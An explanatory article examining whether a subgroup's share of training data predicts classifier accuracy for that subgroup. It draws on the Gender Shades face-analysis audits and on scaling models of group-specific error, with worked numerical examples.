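# The Data Proportionality Hypothesis: does a subgroup's share of the data predict how well a classifier works for it?

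## What exactly does the hypothesis claim?

The data proportionality hypothesis is the claim that a subgroup's share of the data predicts how well a classifier will work for that subgroup compared with others. If women supply a fifth of the faces in a dataset, software trained on it should make more mistakes on women than on men, and its mistakes on women should become rarer as their share rises. Regulators and companies act on this expectation. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its British and Canadian counterparts told makers of medical software that their datasets should represent the population the software will serve (Keeling 2023, *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*). After the Gender Shades audit of commercial face-analysis software in 2018, companies collected more data on the groups their products had served badly.

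Papers assume this claim more often than they name it. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, call it "the prevailing assumption" that more training data from a subgroup improves performance on it. Keeling describes an "explanatory assumption", pervasive in medicine, that biases in the training data account for gaps between groups. The underlying problem has several names. Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, list sampling bias, representation bias and data imbalance bias, and know of no formal definition.

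### Training, testing and scoring

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as malignant or benign for a lung nodule, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers assemble a training set of examples, each marked with the right answer, or label, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to correct its wrong guesses. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) explains that, with enough labelled examples, such a system can classify things it has never encountered. Many systems now learn in two stages, pre-training on a large general collection and then fine-tuning on a smaller specialised one, so a "training share" may refer to either stage.

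Developers check whether the rule works by scoring it on a test set, which holds labelled examples that the model did not see during training. For example, in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used 80% of each tabular dataset for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. A benchmark is a test set that many developers use to compare their models.

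A subgroup is a part of the population that shares one or more attributes. Sex and skin type are familiar attributes, but the attribute can also be the hospital scanner that took an image or the direction from which an X-ray was taken. An intersectional subgroup combines two attributes, as in "darker-skinned women".

The claim also depends on what "works well" means. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. It correctly flags 80 of the sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of the healthy ones. Its accuracy, the fraction of its predictions that are correct, is 89% (80 sick and 810 healthy patients). Its false positive rate, the fraction of healthy patients it flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Its false negative rate, the fraction of sick patients it misses, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. A classifier that labeled everyone healthy would miss every case but have a higher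 accuracy, 90%.

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. A lower threshold means fewer missed cases and more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, do not compare groups by their rates of missed cases and false alarms, because a developer can always reduce one by increasing the other.

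A gap is the difference between two subgroups on a stated measure, and its size can depend on the measure chosen. For example, the Adult dataset is a standard set of records from which classifiers predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Men make up 68% of it, according to Ceccon and colleagues, and 31% of the men but only 11% of the women are in the high-income class. A classifier that always answers "no" is therefore right about 69% of the men and 89% of the women, so its accuracy is 20 points higher for the smaller group even though it has learned nothing. The gap in false negative rate is zero, because the classifier misses every high earner of either sex.

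### Share, number and prevalence

Three quantities tend to blur together in talk of "representation". Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, keep them apart with some light notation. If a dataset has n examples and n_g of them come from group g, the group's share, or allocation, is

α_g = n_g / n.

Its prevalence, γ_g, is the probability that a random member of the population belongs to the group, where "population" means the people on whom the classifier will be used. (Doctors also use "prevalence" for the frequency of a disease. Here it always refers to the group.)

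A group can have a smaller share of one dataset than of another but more examples in it. A group that makes up 5% of a million images has 50,000 examples, ten times as many as a group that makes up half of a 10,000-image dataset. Separating the effects of share and number requires datasets of different sizes, such as one with 5,000 examples of the group among 10,000 and another with 5,000 among 100,000. If the classifier works equally well for the group in both cases, the number mattered and the share did not. If it works better with the larger dataset, examples of other people also helped. The scaling formula that Rolf and colleagues propose allows for both effects, with one term for the group's own examples and another for the total.

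A group's share of the training data can also differ from its prevalence in the population. A group with 10% of the training data and 5% of the population is over-represented relative to the population but still a small minority of the data. Zhioua and Binkytė use the population as their standard. They define underrepresentation bias as the change in the gap when the training mix departs from the population's ratio, with training set size held constant. They use a separate term, sample size bias, for the effect of having too little data overall in the right proportions. Researchers who study "balanced" data usually use equal shares as the standard instead, and a dataset can meet one of these standards while falling far short of the other.

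A subgroup's share of the data can depend on whether one counts images or people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a collection of mugshot-style photographs of white and African American men and women. African American men account for 44% of the images but only about a third of the people, because they appear in more photographs each. Rolf and colleagues concede that the number of examples is "an imperfect proxy of representation", and the difference between these two counts is one of the less serious reasons.

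### Four versions of the claim

With these terms in hand, the hypothesis breaks up into at least four claims, and each needs its own test.

According to the ranking version, a classifier works better for subgroups with larger shares of the training data. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, states this as fact: a dataset of men and lighter-skinned people "will misidentify darker-skinned females more often". A single classifier that reliably measures as well or better on the group with the smaller share would refute the hypothesis as a rule, but refuting it as a tendency would take many such cases.

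The intervention version claims that raising a subgroup's share of the training data, while keeping the total fixed, improves performance on that subgroup. A flat or falling curve of performance against share would refute it. To measure this curve, Alloula and colleagues build eleven fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which a subgroup's share runs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and fit a straight line to the resulting performance. The slope is one way to express allocation sensitivity, the amount by which performance on a subgroup changes with its share. Because the total is fixed, each added example from one group replaces one from another, so the experiment measures the effect of swapping examples between groups. When Petersen and colleagues raised the share of women in a set of brain scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease, the model became slightly better for both women and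 men. The women's result fits the intervention version, but the men's contradicts it because their share had fallen.

According to the parity version, equal training shares bring equal performance. Any reliable gap at equal shares counts against it. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) reports such a gap in classifiers that look for signs of depression in social media posts, with higher error rates for people of color than for white users even with the same amount of training data from each group.

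Parity is a different claim from the claim that equal shares are the best possible mix. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe full balance as a "widely acknowledged strategy" and calculate how an idealised classifier would perform on a balanced test set under 117,649 different training mixes. Full balance gives an average accuracy of 0.921 across subgroups, and a tenth of all the mixes reach about 0.918 or more. Balance is therefore a good choice in this model, but many other mixes do about as well. The average also doesn't show whether accuracy is equal across subgroups.

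In the test-set version of the hypothesis, a subgroup's share of the test data, rather than the training data, predicts the classifier's relative performance on that subgroup. This can be tested without retraining, by changing the mix of people in the test set and checking whether the same classifier's accuracy on the subgroup changes by more than chance would explain. An ordinary image classifier processes each image separately, so there is little reason to expect its output for one woman's face to depend on how many other women are in the test set.

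A group's share of the test set may still correlate with performance, because developers often split one collection at random into training and test sets, so a group that is rare in one is rare in the other. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* warns that this makes reported performance gaps harder to interpret, and resamples the test set until the groups are comparable. Ceccon and colleagues instead change the training data, removing up to all of a disadvantaged group while leaving the group in the test set. Buolamwini (2017), in *Gender Shades*, forcefully makes a separate criticism of benchmarks, that a skewed test set can hide a performance gap in the pooled score. This can be true even if the test-set version of the hypothesis is false.

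The invented figures below illustrate how the ranking, intervention and parity versions differ. In each task, a developer trains a classifier twice on the same total number of examples, once with 80% from group A and 20% from group B, and once with half from each.

| Task | A's accuracy at 80% share | B's accuracy at 20% share | A's accuracy at 50% share | B's accuracy at 50% share | Versions that hold |
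|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 93% | 90% | Ranking, intervention |
| 2 | 88% | 91% | 86% | 94% | Intervention only |
| 3 | 92% | 86% | 92% | 86% | Ranking only |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Parity only |

An auditor who saw only the 80/20 result for task 3 would find a six-point gap in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and might well recommend a costly effort to recruit more of group B, which would achieve nothing. In task 2, more data from B helps B, but B was already ahead, so the gap grows from three points to eight. Anyone who saw only the balanced run of task 4 would think balancing had worked, although share makes no difference in that task.

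### Why a correlation is not enough

If an audit of twenty subgroups found that accuracy rose consistently with a subgroup's share of the data, that would support the ranking version of the hypothesis for that classifier. It would not show that share causes the differences in accuracy, because scarce subgroups often differ from the rest in other ways too.

A classifier may work less well for a subgroup for reasons other than the subgroup's share of the data. The subgroup's images may be worse. Buolamwini points out that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and adding similar photographs can't restore the information lost to underexposure. The labels may also be worse. Keeling notes that screening tools for dementia are less reliable for racial minorities in the United States, so a model trained on the resulting diagnoses will tend to reproduce their errors.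 Finally, the task itself may be harder. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue, which partly obscures the chest in a frontal X-ray, is one reason some lung and chest conditions are harder to detect in women, even for a model trained only on women.

Some authors include these problems in the definition of underrepresentation. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as a situation in which data "may be less informative or less reliably collected" for part of the population. The concern is reasonable, but this definition makes the hypothesis nearly impossible to refute, since any defect in a group's data would count as a shortage of data.

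Face recognition software, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, often produces more false matches for African Americans than for white people. Press reports blamed darker skin, but the two groups also differ on average in face shape and hairstyle. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes how Krishnapriya and colleagues tried to separate skin tone from these other differences by looking only at African American men. They took pairs of photographs of different men that the software scored as similar enough to risk a false match, took other pairs with mid-range scores, and had three people rate the skin tone in each photograph. If darker skin caused the false matches, darker ratings should have been more common in the high-similarity pairs, but the researchers found no clear shift.

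A better way to test the effect of share than correlating it with performance across groups is to compare performance on the same group under two training mixes, because the group's inherent difficulty is then present in both. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* comes close to this with two large eye-image models, each pre-trained on a different cohort of patients. People under 40 made up 27.9% of one cohort and 1.5% of the other, while people over 70 made up 3.6% and 51.8%. In detecting diabetic eye disease, the model from the younger cohort had an AUC 0.073 higher than the other model's on young patients and 0.047 lower on old ones. This result favours the hypothesis, but the cohorts may also differ in ways other than age, such as equipment or the stage of disease at which patients are seen, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of share.

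A controlled swap within one dataset does isolate the effect of the mix. If accuracy on group B rises as B's share rises, then data from B helps B, but a shortage of that data may not explain the whole original gap. In task 1 of the table, equal shares shrink the gap from ten points to three, so something other than share must account for the remaining three.

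## What did the Gender Shades audit show about data and accuracy?

The hypothesis owes much of its fame to Gender Shades, an audit of software that labels a photographed face "male" or "female". Joy Buolamwini carried out the first version for her master's thesis at MIT in 2017. The next year, she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published a revised version as a conference paper. The audit measured the software's failures carefully but provides much weaker evidence about their cause. Many people nonetheless cite it as evidence that the software failed on darker-skinned women because developers had trained it on too few of them.

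### Testing on members of parliament

Testing how well software works for darker-skinned women requires a test set with plenty of them. Buolamwini checked two existing benchmarks by labelling one photograph of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale dermatologists use to classify skin by its reaction to sunlight. In the audit, types I to III count as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". Women made up 24.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4%, or 22 people. Adience, a collection of Flickr photographs, was 52.0% female, but about 86% of its people were lighter-skinned.

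Buolamwini therefore built a new test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries all have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin types. According to the paper, darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. The portraits are an easy test, since most of the politicians face the camera in good light with a neutral or smiling expression.

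The numbers in the thesis and the paper differ slightly. For the thesis, one research assistant with no training in the Fitzpatrick scale labelled the portraits. For the paper, three people labelled them and a dermatologist settled the skin types, which changed the subgroup sizes a little. Both test the spring 2017 versions of commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The thesis also tests a free research classifier that Levi and Hassner described in 2015, known as the Adience classifier after the dataset.

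The table gives the percentage of each subgroup that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Figures from | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Paper | 93.7% | 79.2% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Face++ | Paper | 90.0% | 65.5% | 99.3% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| IBM | Paper | 87.9% | 65.3% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 99.7% |
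| Adience | Thesis | 77.8% | 63.2% | 72.7% | 68.7% | 99.7% |

All four classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's got about one in five of them wrong, and the other three got more than one in three wrong. (Anyone who looks up the paper will find these accuracies under the heading "positive predictive value", which normally means the fraction of "female" verdicts that are right. The heading seems to be a slip. In a group that contains only women, every verdict of "female" is right, so that measure would always be 100%.)

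Differences in photo quality could have contributed to the gap in error rates between skin types. The European portraits tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose than the African ones, and almost all the lighter-skinned politicians sat in European parliaments, while most of the darker-skinned ones sat in African parliaments. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent and about a fifth of the members were lighter-skinned. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The error rates on darker-skinned women were 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the South African sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

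### The missing training data

The audit measured the composition of benchmarks, while most versions of the hypothesis are about training data. But if public collections of faces contain few darker-skinned women, the companies' private collections probably do too, since both are likely to draw on the same sorts of photographs. Many collectors also use automatic detection software to find faces, and if that software misses darker faces, the resulting dataset will contain too few of them.

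But this is a guess about the three commercial products, because Buolamwini and Gebru found that the companies' documentation made "no mention of what training data was used". The companies also did not report results on the existing gender benchmarks, and IJB-A was built for detecting and recognising faces, not for classifying gender. Without the training shares, the audit could not test the ranking version of the hypothesis on these products. Buolamwini and Gebru were fairly cautious about the cause, suggesting that darker skin may go together with face shapes or gender presentation that were rarer in the training data.

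The Face++ results show how unreliable a guess about training data can be. Buolamwini and Gebru included the software because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tend to do better on their own populations. Face++ had its best result on darker-skinned men, at 99.3% against 99.2% for lighter-skinned men. That difference is trivial (about two errors among 318 men and three among 385), but one might expect a Chinese company to have few photographs of African men, in which case the hypothesis would predict clearly worse results for darker-skinned men. Among women, the software was 28.5 points less accurate on darker skin than on lighter skin. A general shortage of darker-skinned faces can't easily explain both results. A shortage of darker-skinned women in particular could, and so could a tendency to read darker faces as male, which would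 cause errors on women and hide them on men. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without the training data.

### The Adience classifier

The thesis comes closer to testing the hypothesis with the Adience classifier. Buolamwini assumes this classifier was trained on the Adience dataset, and she had counted the people in that dataset by subgroup, so each subgroup's share of the data can be compared with its error rate.

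| Subgroup | Share of the people in Adience | Error rate of the Adience classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned women | 44.6% | 31.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Darker-skinned women | 7.4% | 36.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.4% | 27.3% |

The results for skin type fit the hypothesis. Darker-skinned people were scarce in the data, and the classifier had a higher error rate for them (31.8%) than for lighter-skinned people (13.3%). Error rates also differed within South Africa, at 35.5% for darker-skinned people and 10.2% for lighter-skinned people.

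The results for sex do not fit the hypothesis. Women were a slight majority of the dataset, but the classifier was right about 65.88% of women, compared with 87.34% of men. Lighter-skinned women were the largest of the four subgroups but had the second-highest error rate, above that of the smallest subgroup. This contradicts the ranking version of the hypothesis. It also counts against the parity version, since lighter-skinned women and men had nearly equal shares of the data but error rates 31 points apart. Buolamwini noticed the discrepancy and wrote that "representation in training may not be the only factor to consider".

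Some of the accuracy gap between women and men may come from the classifier's threshold. The classifier labeled every misclassified woman as male, so a threshold that favors "male" produces many errors on women and few on men. The results for lighter-skinned faces fit this pattern, and a developer could even out those errors by moving the threshold, without adding any photographs. On darker-skinned faces, the classifier made many errors on both women and men, and no threshold could remove them all.

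The comparison has other weaknesses. The shares count people rather than photographs. Adience consists of personal snapshots, which may differ from official portraits in ways that matter more for women than for men. The comparison also covers only one classifier, but in 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nine gender classifiers and found all of them less accurate on women, by 1.8 to 12.5 points.

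In her thesis, Buolamwini expected the commercial products to beat the Adience classifier everywhere, because companies can train on far larger datasets than researchers can. IBM's product was much more accurate than the Adience classifier in Europe (97.2% against 86.2%), but less accurate in Rwanda (67.1% against 74.7%) and Senegal (69.4% against 71.1%). Rwanda and Senegal have small parliaments, so a handful of faces accounts for the differences there. Still, if IBM did have much more data, it gave IBM's product no advantage over the Adience classifier in these two countries.

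### What happened after the companies responded

The companies received the paper in December 2017, before its publication, and all three soon released new versions of their software. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other subgroup. Overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

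The gap in error rate between the best-served and worst-served subgroups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM's shrank less, from 34.4 points to 16.7. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a similar test, while the re-audit found 16.97%. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the scoring, because IBM counted only answers with confidence scores above 99%.

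Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, similar to the error rates of the three original products a year earlier.

The companies attributed much of their improvement to data. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had reduced its error rates for darker-skinned people by up to 20 times, and said AI technologies are "only as good as the data used to train them". According to Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft improves facial recognition tech to better recognize darker skin tones* (2018), the company did this by expanding its training datasets. IBM, which had also improved its software, said that training on "balanced data" was critical to trust, according to The Mercury News (2018). IBM promised to release a dataset of 36,000 faces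 with equal numbers by ethnicity, gender and age.

The improvement may well be a case of the intervention version of the hypothesis, but the companies changed several things and disclosed few of them. MediaPost's *Microsoft's Facial Recognition Improves Across Genders, Skin Tones* mentions that Microsoft's engineers had also worked on the gender classifier's modelling. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the improvement came from that and how much from the new photographs. Expanding a dataset can also change a group's share and its number of examples at the same time, so even a perfect record of Microsoft's results could not separate their effects.

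The companies also knew what the test would be. The paper explained how to collect the portraits from public websites, so even without the benchmark itself, a company could have tuned its software to similar pictures. Amazon and Kairos don't make a good control group, because nobody had measured their accuracy in 2017. They may have started out worse and improved just as much as the audited companies.

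The re-audit results rule out some explanations. Every company's errors fell for both sexes, whereas a shift in threshold would have reduced errors on women but increased them on men. The re-audit also used the same photographs, and Microsoft still cut its error rate on darker-skinned women to 1.5%, which would have been impossible if poor exposure had destroyed the information needed to classify them. Most of the original errors therefore came from the software, including whatever data had shaped it.

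### Changing the skin colour in the photographs

Results in the thesis hint that skin colour was not the main obstacle. The thesis lists 15 darker-skinned women in the European parliaments, and neither Face++ nor Microsoft misclassified any of them. At their African error rates, Face++ would have misclassified about five and Microsoft about three. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the skin labels were doubtful. Under the dermatologist's labels used in the paper, only about eight women in the European parliaments were darker-skinned.

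In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), a team led by IBM researchers, tested whether a classifier would change its answer if only a woman's skin became lighter. The benchmark's terms of use prevented them from using it directly, so they collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and labelled them "dark" or "light" themselves. IBM's August 2018 classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the dark-skinned women in this set and at least 98.5% of every other subgroup.

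They first converted each photograph to a format that stores brightness separately from colour. Almost all the variation in skin among the portraits was in brightness, so they could change a person's apparent skin type simply by finding the pixels that show skin and altering only their brightness. They used two methods. The first changes the brightness of every skin pixel by the same amount, which is quick but often looks unnatural. The second, optimal transport, reshapes the whole range of brightness values to match a chosen target and gives more realistic pictures.

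IBM's classifier gives each face a score between 0 and 1 and labels it male if the score is above 0.5. Lightening the dark-skinned women's faces changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of them with the simple method and 76.6% with optimal transport. Darkening the light-skinned women's faces had even less effect, and of 296 women, none became misclassified with the simple method and two with optimal transport. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on the classifier's decisions.

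"Minimal" slightly understates the effect of skin tone. Lightening corrected the classifier's answer for five dark-skinned women with the simple method and nine with optimal transport. Those nine are a small share of the 212 dark-skinned women in the set, but about a quarter of the 33 whom the paper counts as misclassified. Optimal transport also produced a small average change in score that chance does not readily explain. Skin tone therefore probably accounts for some of the errors, but well under half.

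The researchers next examined whether hair length explained the errors. Of the 33 misclassified women, 29 had short hair. Among dark-skinned women, the classifier correctly identified 75% of those with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. Among light-skinned women, it correctly identified 90% and 99.5%, so a gap between skin types remained at either hair length. The researchers then trained new classifiers on faces cropped to leave the hair out. One correctly identified 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women, and a stronger one still had a gap of at least 15 points. The gap can therefore occur even when a classifier cannot see hair. IBM's commercial classifier may still have relied on hair, because the cropping experiment used different classifiers.

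In a third experiment, the team trained a small neural network on about 163,000 celebrity photographs and searched for the smallest part of each face that was enough to produce the network's gender classification. These parts were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, and the nose and forehead for men. The team suspected that the network had learned to associate women with make-up, which celebrities wear more heavily than most people do. They did not test this by retraining the network on other faces.

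These findings are limited evidence about Gender Shades. The skin-colour experiment used IBM's updated classifier rather than the 2017 version, which misclassified about twice as many darker-skinned women and may have depended more on skin tone. Most of the authors worked for IBM and were examining their employer's product. Altering a photograph can also show what a trained classifier responds to, but not how different training data would have changed the classifier. Later studies of face recognition examined this by controlling the training mix.

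Muthukumar and colleagues set out to build a classifier unaffected by skin type, which would have made diverse training data less necessary, and found that skin type already had almost no effect on IBM's classifier. They still recommended training data that vary by profession, culture and economic status as well as by ethnicity. They point out that the training data are balanced between women and men, but that both are celebrities. A classifier trained on such photographs could have trouble with a female member of parliament who has short hair and wears no lipstick, even if half of the faces were women's.

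## Why should more examples of a group help, and where does the help end?

Having little data from a group can make a classifier perform worse for that group in two ways. Training algorithms minimise average error, so a group with a small share of the data has little influence on the classifier. The algorithm also has few examples from which to learn patterns specific to the group, so what it learns about the group is uncertain. This uncertainty depends mainly on the number of examples from the group rather than its share. Some error remains however much data a developer collects.

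### The pull of the average

Most classifiers learn by empirical risk minimisation, in which the algorithm searches for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. That average weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the examples. If a group supplies 5% of the examples, cutting its error rate by ten percentage points lowers the average by half a point. Cutting everyone else's error rate by 0.6 points lowers the average by 0.57 points, so an algorithm that could make only one of these improvements would make the second.

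*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy model that must output the same number for everybody. The right answer is 1 for every member of one group and −1 for every member of the other, and each person's penalty is the squared distance from the right answer. With equal groups, the best output is 0, and everyone has a penalty of 1. If the groups split 90 to 10, the best output is 0.8, which gives each member of the large group a penalty of 0.04 and each member of the small group a penalty of 3.24. If the penalty is plain distance instead, the best output is the median, which equals the larger group's answer even if that group has only one extra member. The paper uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average error that hides a high error for some group.

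This example involves no uncertainty. A million people split 90 to 10 would produce the same output as a hundred, so the output depends on the groups' shares and not on the number of people. But the model fits the small group worse only because it has to give everyone the same answer. A model that could tell the groups apart from its inputs would output 1 for one and −1 for the other, which would be correct for both. The pull of the average therefore matters most when a model is too simple to fit both groups, or when nothing in the input distinguishes them.

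Theory for linear models supports this. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) splits a minority group's error into several components and finds that only one depends on the majority's share. That component is the error from fitting a single linear rule to two groups that follow different rules. As the minority's share falls, the fitted rule moves closer to the majority's.

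*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes software that scores school students' written answers. About 3.76% of the answers by students who are still learning English get high scores, and these high-scoring answers make up less than 1% of all answers. The software learns through many small corrections, and a group's influence on each correction is proportional to its share of the answers. The software therefore learns the boundary between a high score and a lower one mostly from other students' answers.

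Poor performance can also shrink a group's share of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues simulate a service that retrains its model on the data of its current users, who leave at a rate equal to the model's error on their group. Two groups start with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy. By chance, one group loses slightly more users, so the next model fits it slightly worse, and more of its users leave. After 500 rounds, almost none of that group's users remain. An auditor would then find a tiny group with a high error rate and might conclude that the errors began with a shortage of data.

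### What a group's own examples add

Small groups would be a source of uncertainty even if an algorithm gave every group equal weight. An estimate of a group's average income from 25 people will usually be further off than an estimate from 2,500. The expected squared error of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of people sampled.

Rolf and colleagues work out what this means for a simple prediction task. Suppose that education, experience and other features affect pay in the same way in two groups, but that each group has its own starting level. If a developer fits one linear model to the pooled data, its expected squared error on group g is roughly

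s² × (1 + 1/n_g + d/n),

where s² is the variation in pay that the features can't explain, d is the number of features, and n_g and n count the group's examples and all examples, as before. Everyone's data help to estimate the effects of the features, but only the group's own members reveal its starting level.

With 10,000 examples, 500 of them from group B, and 20 features, 1/n_g and d/n both equal 0.002 for group B. Estimating group B's single starting level therefore adds as much error as estimating all 20 shared effects. For group A, with 9,500 examples, 1/n_g is about 0.0001. Almost all of the error for both groups comes from the 1 in the formula, which more data does not reduce.

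### The scaling model

Rolf and colleagues propose a more general formula of the same shape:

error on group g = σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

The term σ_g² n_g^(−p) is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The constant σ_g² sets its size, and the exponent p sets how quickly it shrinks. If p is 1, doubling the group's examples halves this term, but if p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many examples. The term τ_g² n^(−q) is the error that examples from any group can reduce. The last term, δ_g, is the error floor, which remains even when the other two terms reach zero.

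If a developer trains a separate model for each group on that group's data alone, examples from other groups can't help, so τ_g is zero. The group's error then depends on its number of examples, not its share. At the other extreme, the groups may be irrelevant to the task. If a suitable model learns to tell cats from dogs equally well from weekday and weekend photographs, σ_g is zero for both groups. Only the total number of photographs then matters, so a developer could replace the weekend photographs with the same number of weekday ones without harming performance on weekend photographs.

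The formula is an assumption about how error behaves, which Rolf and colleagues then test. It implies the intervention version of the hypothesis, because with the total fixed, a larger share means a larger n_g, which lowers error on the group whenever σ_g is above zero. It doesn't imply the parity version, because equal shares bring equal errors only if the groups have the same constants or the differences between their constants happen to cancel. The ranking version can fail for the same reason, since a large group with a high floor can have higher error than a small group with a low one.

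The formula also applies only above some minimum number of examples per group. It can't describe a classifier trained on no data from the group, because the term for the group's own examples would be infinite.

### A worked example

Suppose σ² is 2 and τ² is 1 for both groups, p and q are both 0.5, and the developer has 10,000 examples. The groups differ only in their floors, which are 0.02 for A and 0.08 for B. Group B makes up 5% of the population. The table gives the errors for four training mixes.

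| B's share of the training data | Error on A | Error on B | Gap | Error over the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.179 | 0.13 | 0.057 |
| 12% | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.06 | 0.061 |
| 94% | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.00 | 0.112 |

For example, with 500 examples from B, the group's own term is 2/√500, or 0.089. The shared term is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and the floor is 0.08, so the total is 0.179.

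Raising B's share from 5% to 50% cuts its error by a third and raises A's error by less than a percentage point. The intervention version of the hypothesis therefore holds, but the parity version fails because equal shares still leave a gap of 0.06, which is the difference between the two groups' error floors. More data of the same kind, in the same equal shares, would reduce both errors but not the gap. If the developer instead kept B at 5% and collected a hundred times as much data, the gap would shrink to about 0.067, and it would approach 0.06 as the dataset grew further.

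The gap can fall below 0.06 only if B makes up more than half of the data, and then mostly because the classifier gets worse for A. When B's share is 94%, the two groups' errors are about equal, but A's error is almost twice what it was at equal shares and B's is barely lower.

Adding data works better than swapping it. If the developer keeps all 9,500 examples from A and collects another 9,000 from B, the errors fall to about 0.048 for A and 0.108 for B. Both groups do better than in the balanced set of 10,000 because the total is larger, but the gap between them is still 0.06.

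### The best mix for the whole population

A developer who cares only about total errors might expect the ideal training set to mirror the population. Under the scaling model it usually doesn't. Rolf and colleagues show that, if every group has the same exponents, the mix that minimises error over the whole population gives group g a share proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)),

where γ_g is the group's prevalence. In the worked example, this gives B about 12% of the training data, more than twice its prevalence. B has so few examples that each new one teaches the model a lot about it, and this outweighs the small number of people who benefit. The overall error hardly changes, from 0.057 to 0.056, but B's error falls by 0.03 and A's rises by less than 0.001.

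If σ is the same for every group, any group whose prevalence is at or below an equal split (half for two groups, a third for three) should get a share of the training data at least as large as its prevalence. With two groups, the minority's share should exceed its prevalence whenever its σ is at least as large as the majority's. If the minority's σ is much smaller, its best share can be below its prevalence, because a few examples are enough to learn about it. In the worked example, this would require B's σ² to be less than about 23% of A's.

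This formula does not include the floors. If a group has the highest error because its floor is high, that error is no reason to collect more of its data.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, derive a similar rule in a different way. They study two groups that must share one linear model, where the designer chooses how much weight to give each group's error. If the designer already knows how each group's features are distributed, the best plan is to collect more examples from groups that carry more weight and have more variable features. This resembles Neyman allocation, a survey design method from 1934. If the designer must also learn those distributions from the sample, and the groups follow very different rules, the best plan moves towards equal numbers from each group, even when one carries more weight.

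They also find that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. The ideal shared model is a compromise between the groups, and an imprecise estimate of it can end up closer to what would suit one of them. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, more data reduce every group's error, so it can't represent this effect.

### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

An error floor can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. The other two are defined by training the same algorithm on many random training sets of the same size. Bias is the error that comes from the difference between the typical trained model and the best possible rule,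 and variance is the error that comes from the scatter of individual models around the typical one.

Suppose 30% of people with identical records earn over $50,000. The best rule predicts "no" for all of them and is wrong 30% of the time. This error is noise. Now suppose that 80 of 100 trained models predict "no" and 20 predict "yes". The typical prediction is the best one, so there is no bias, but the disagreement raises the average error rate to 38%. With larger training sets, more of the models would predict "no", and the average error rate would fall towards 30%.

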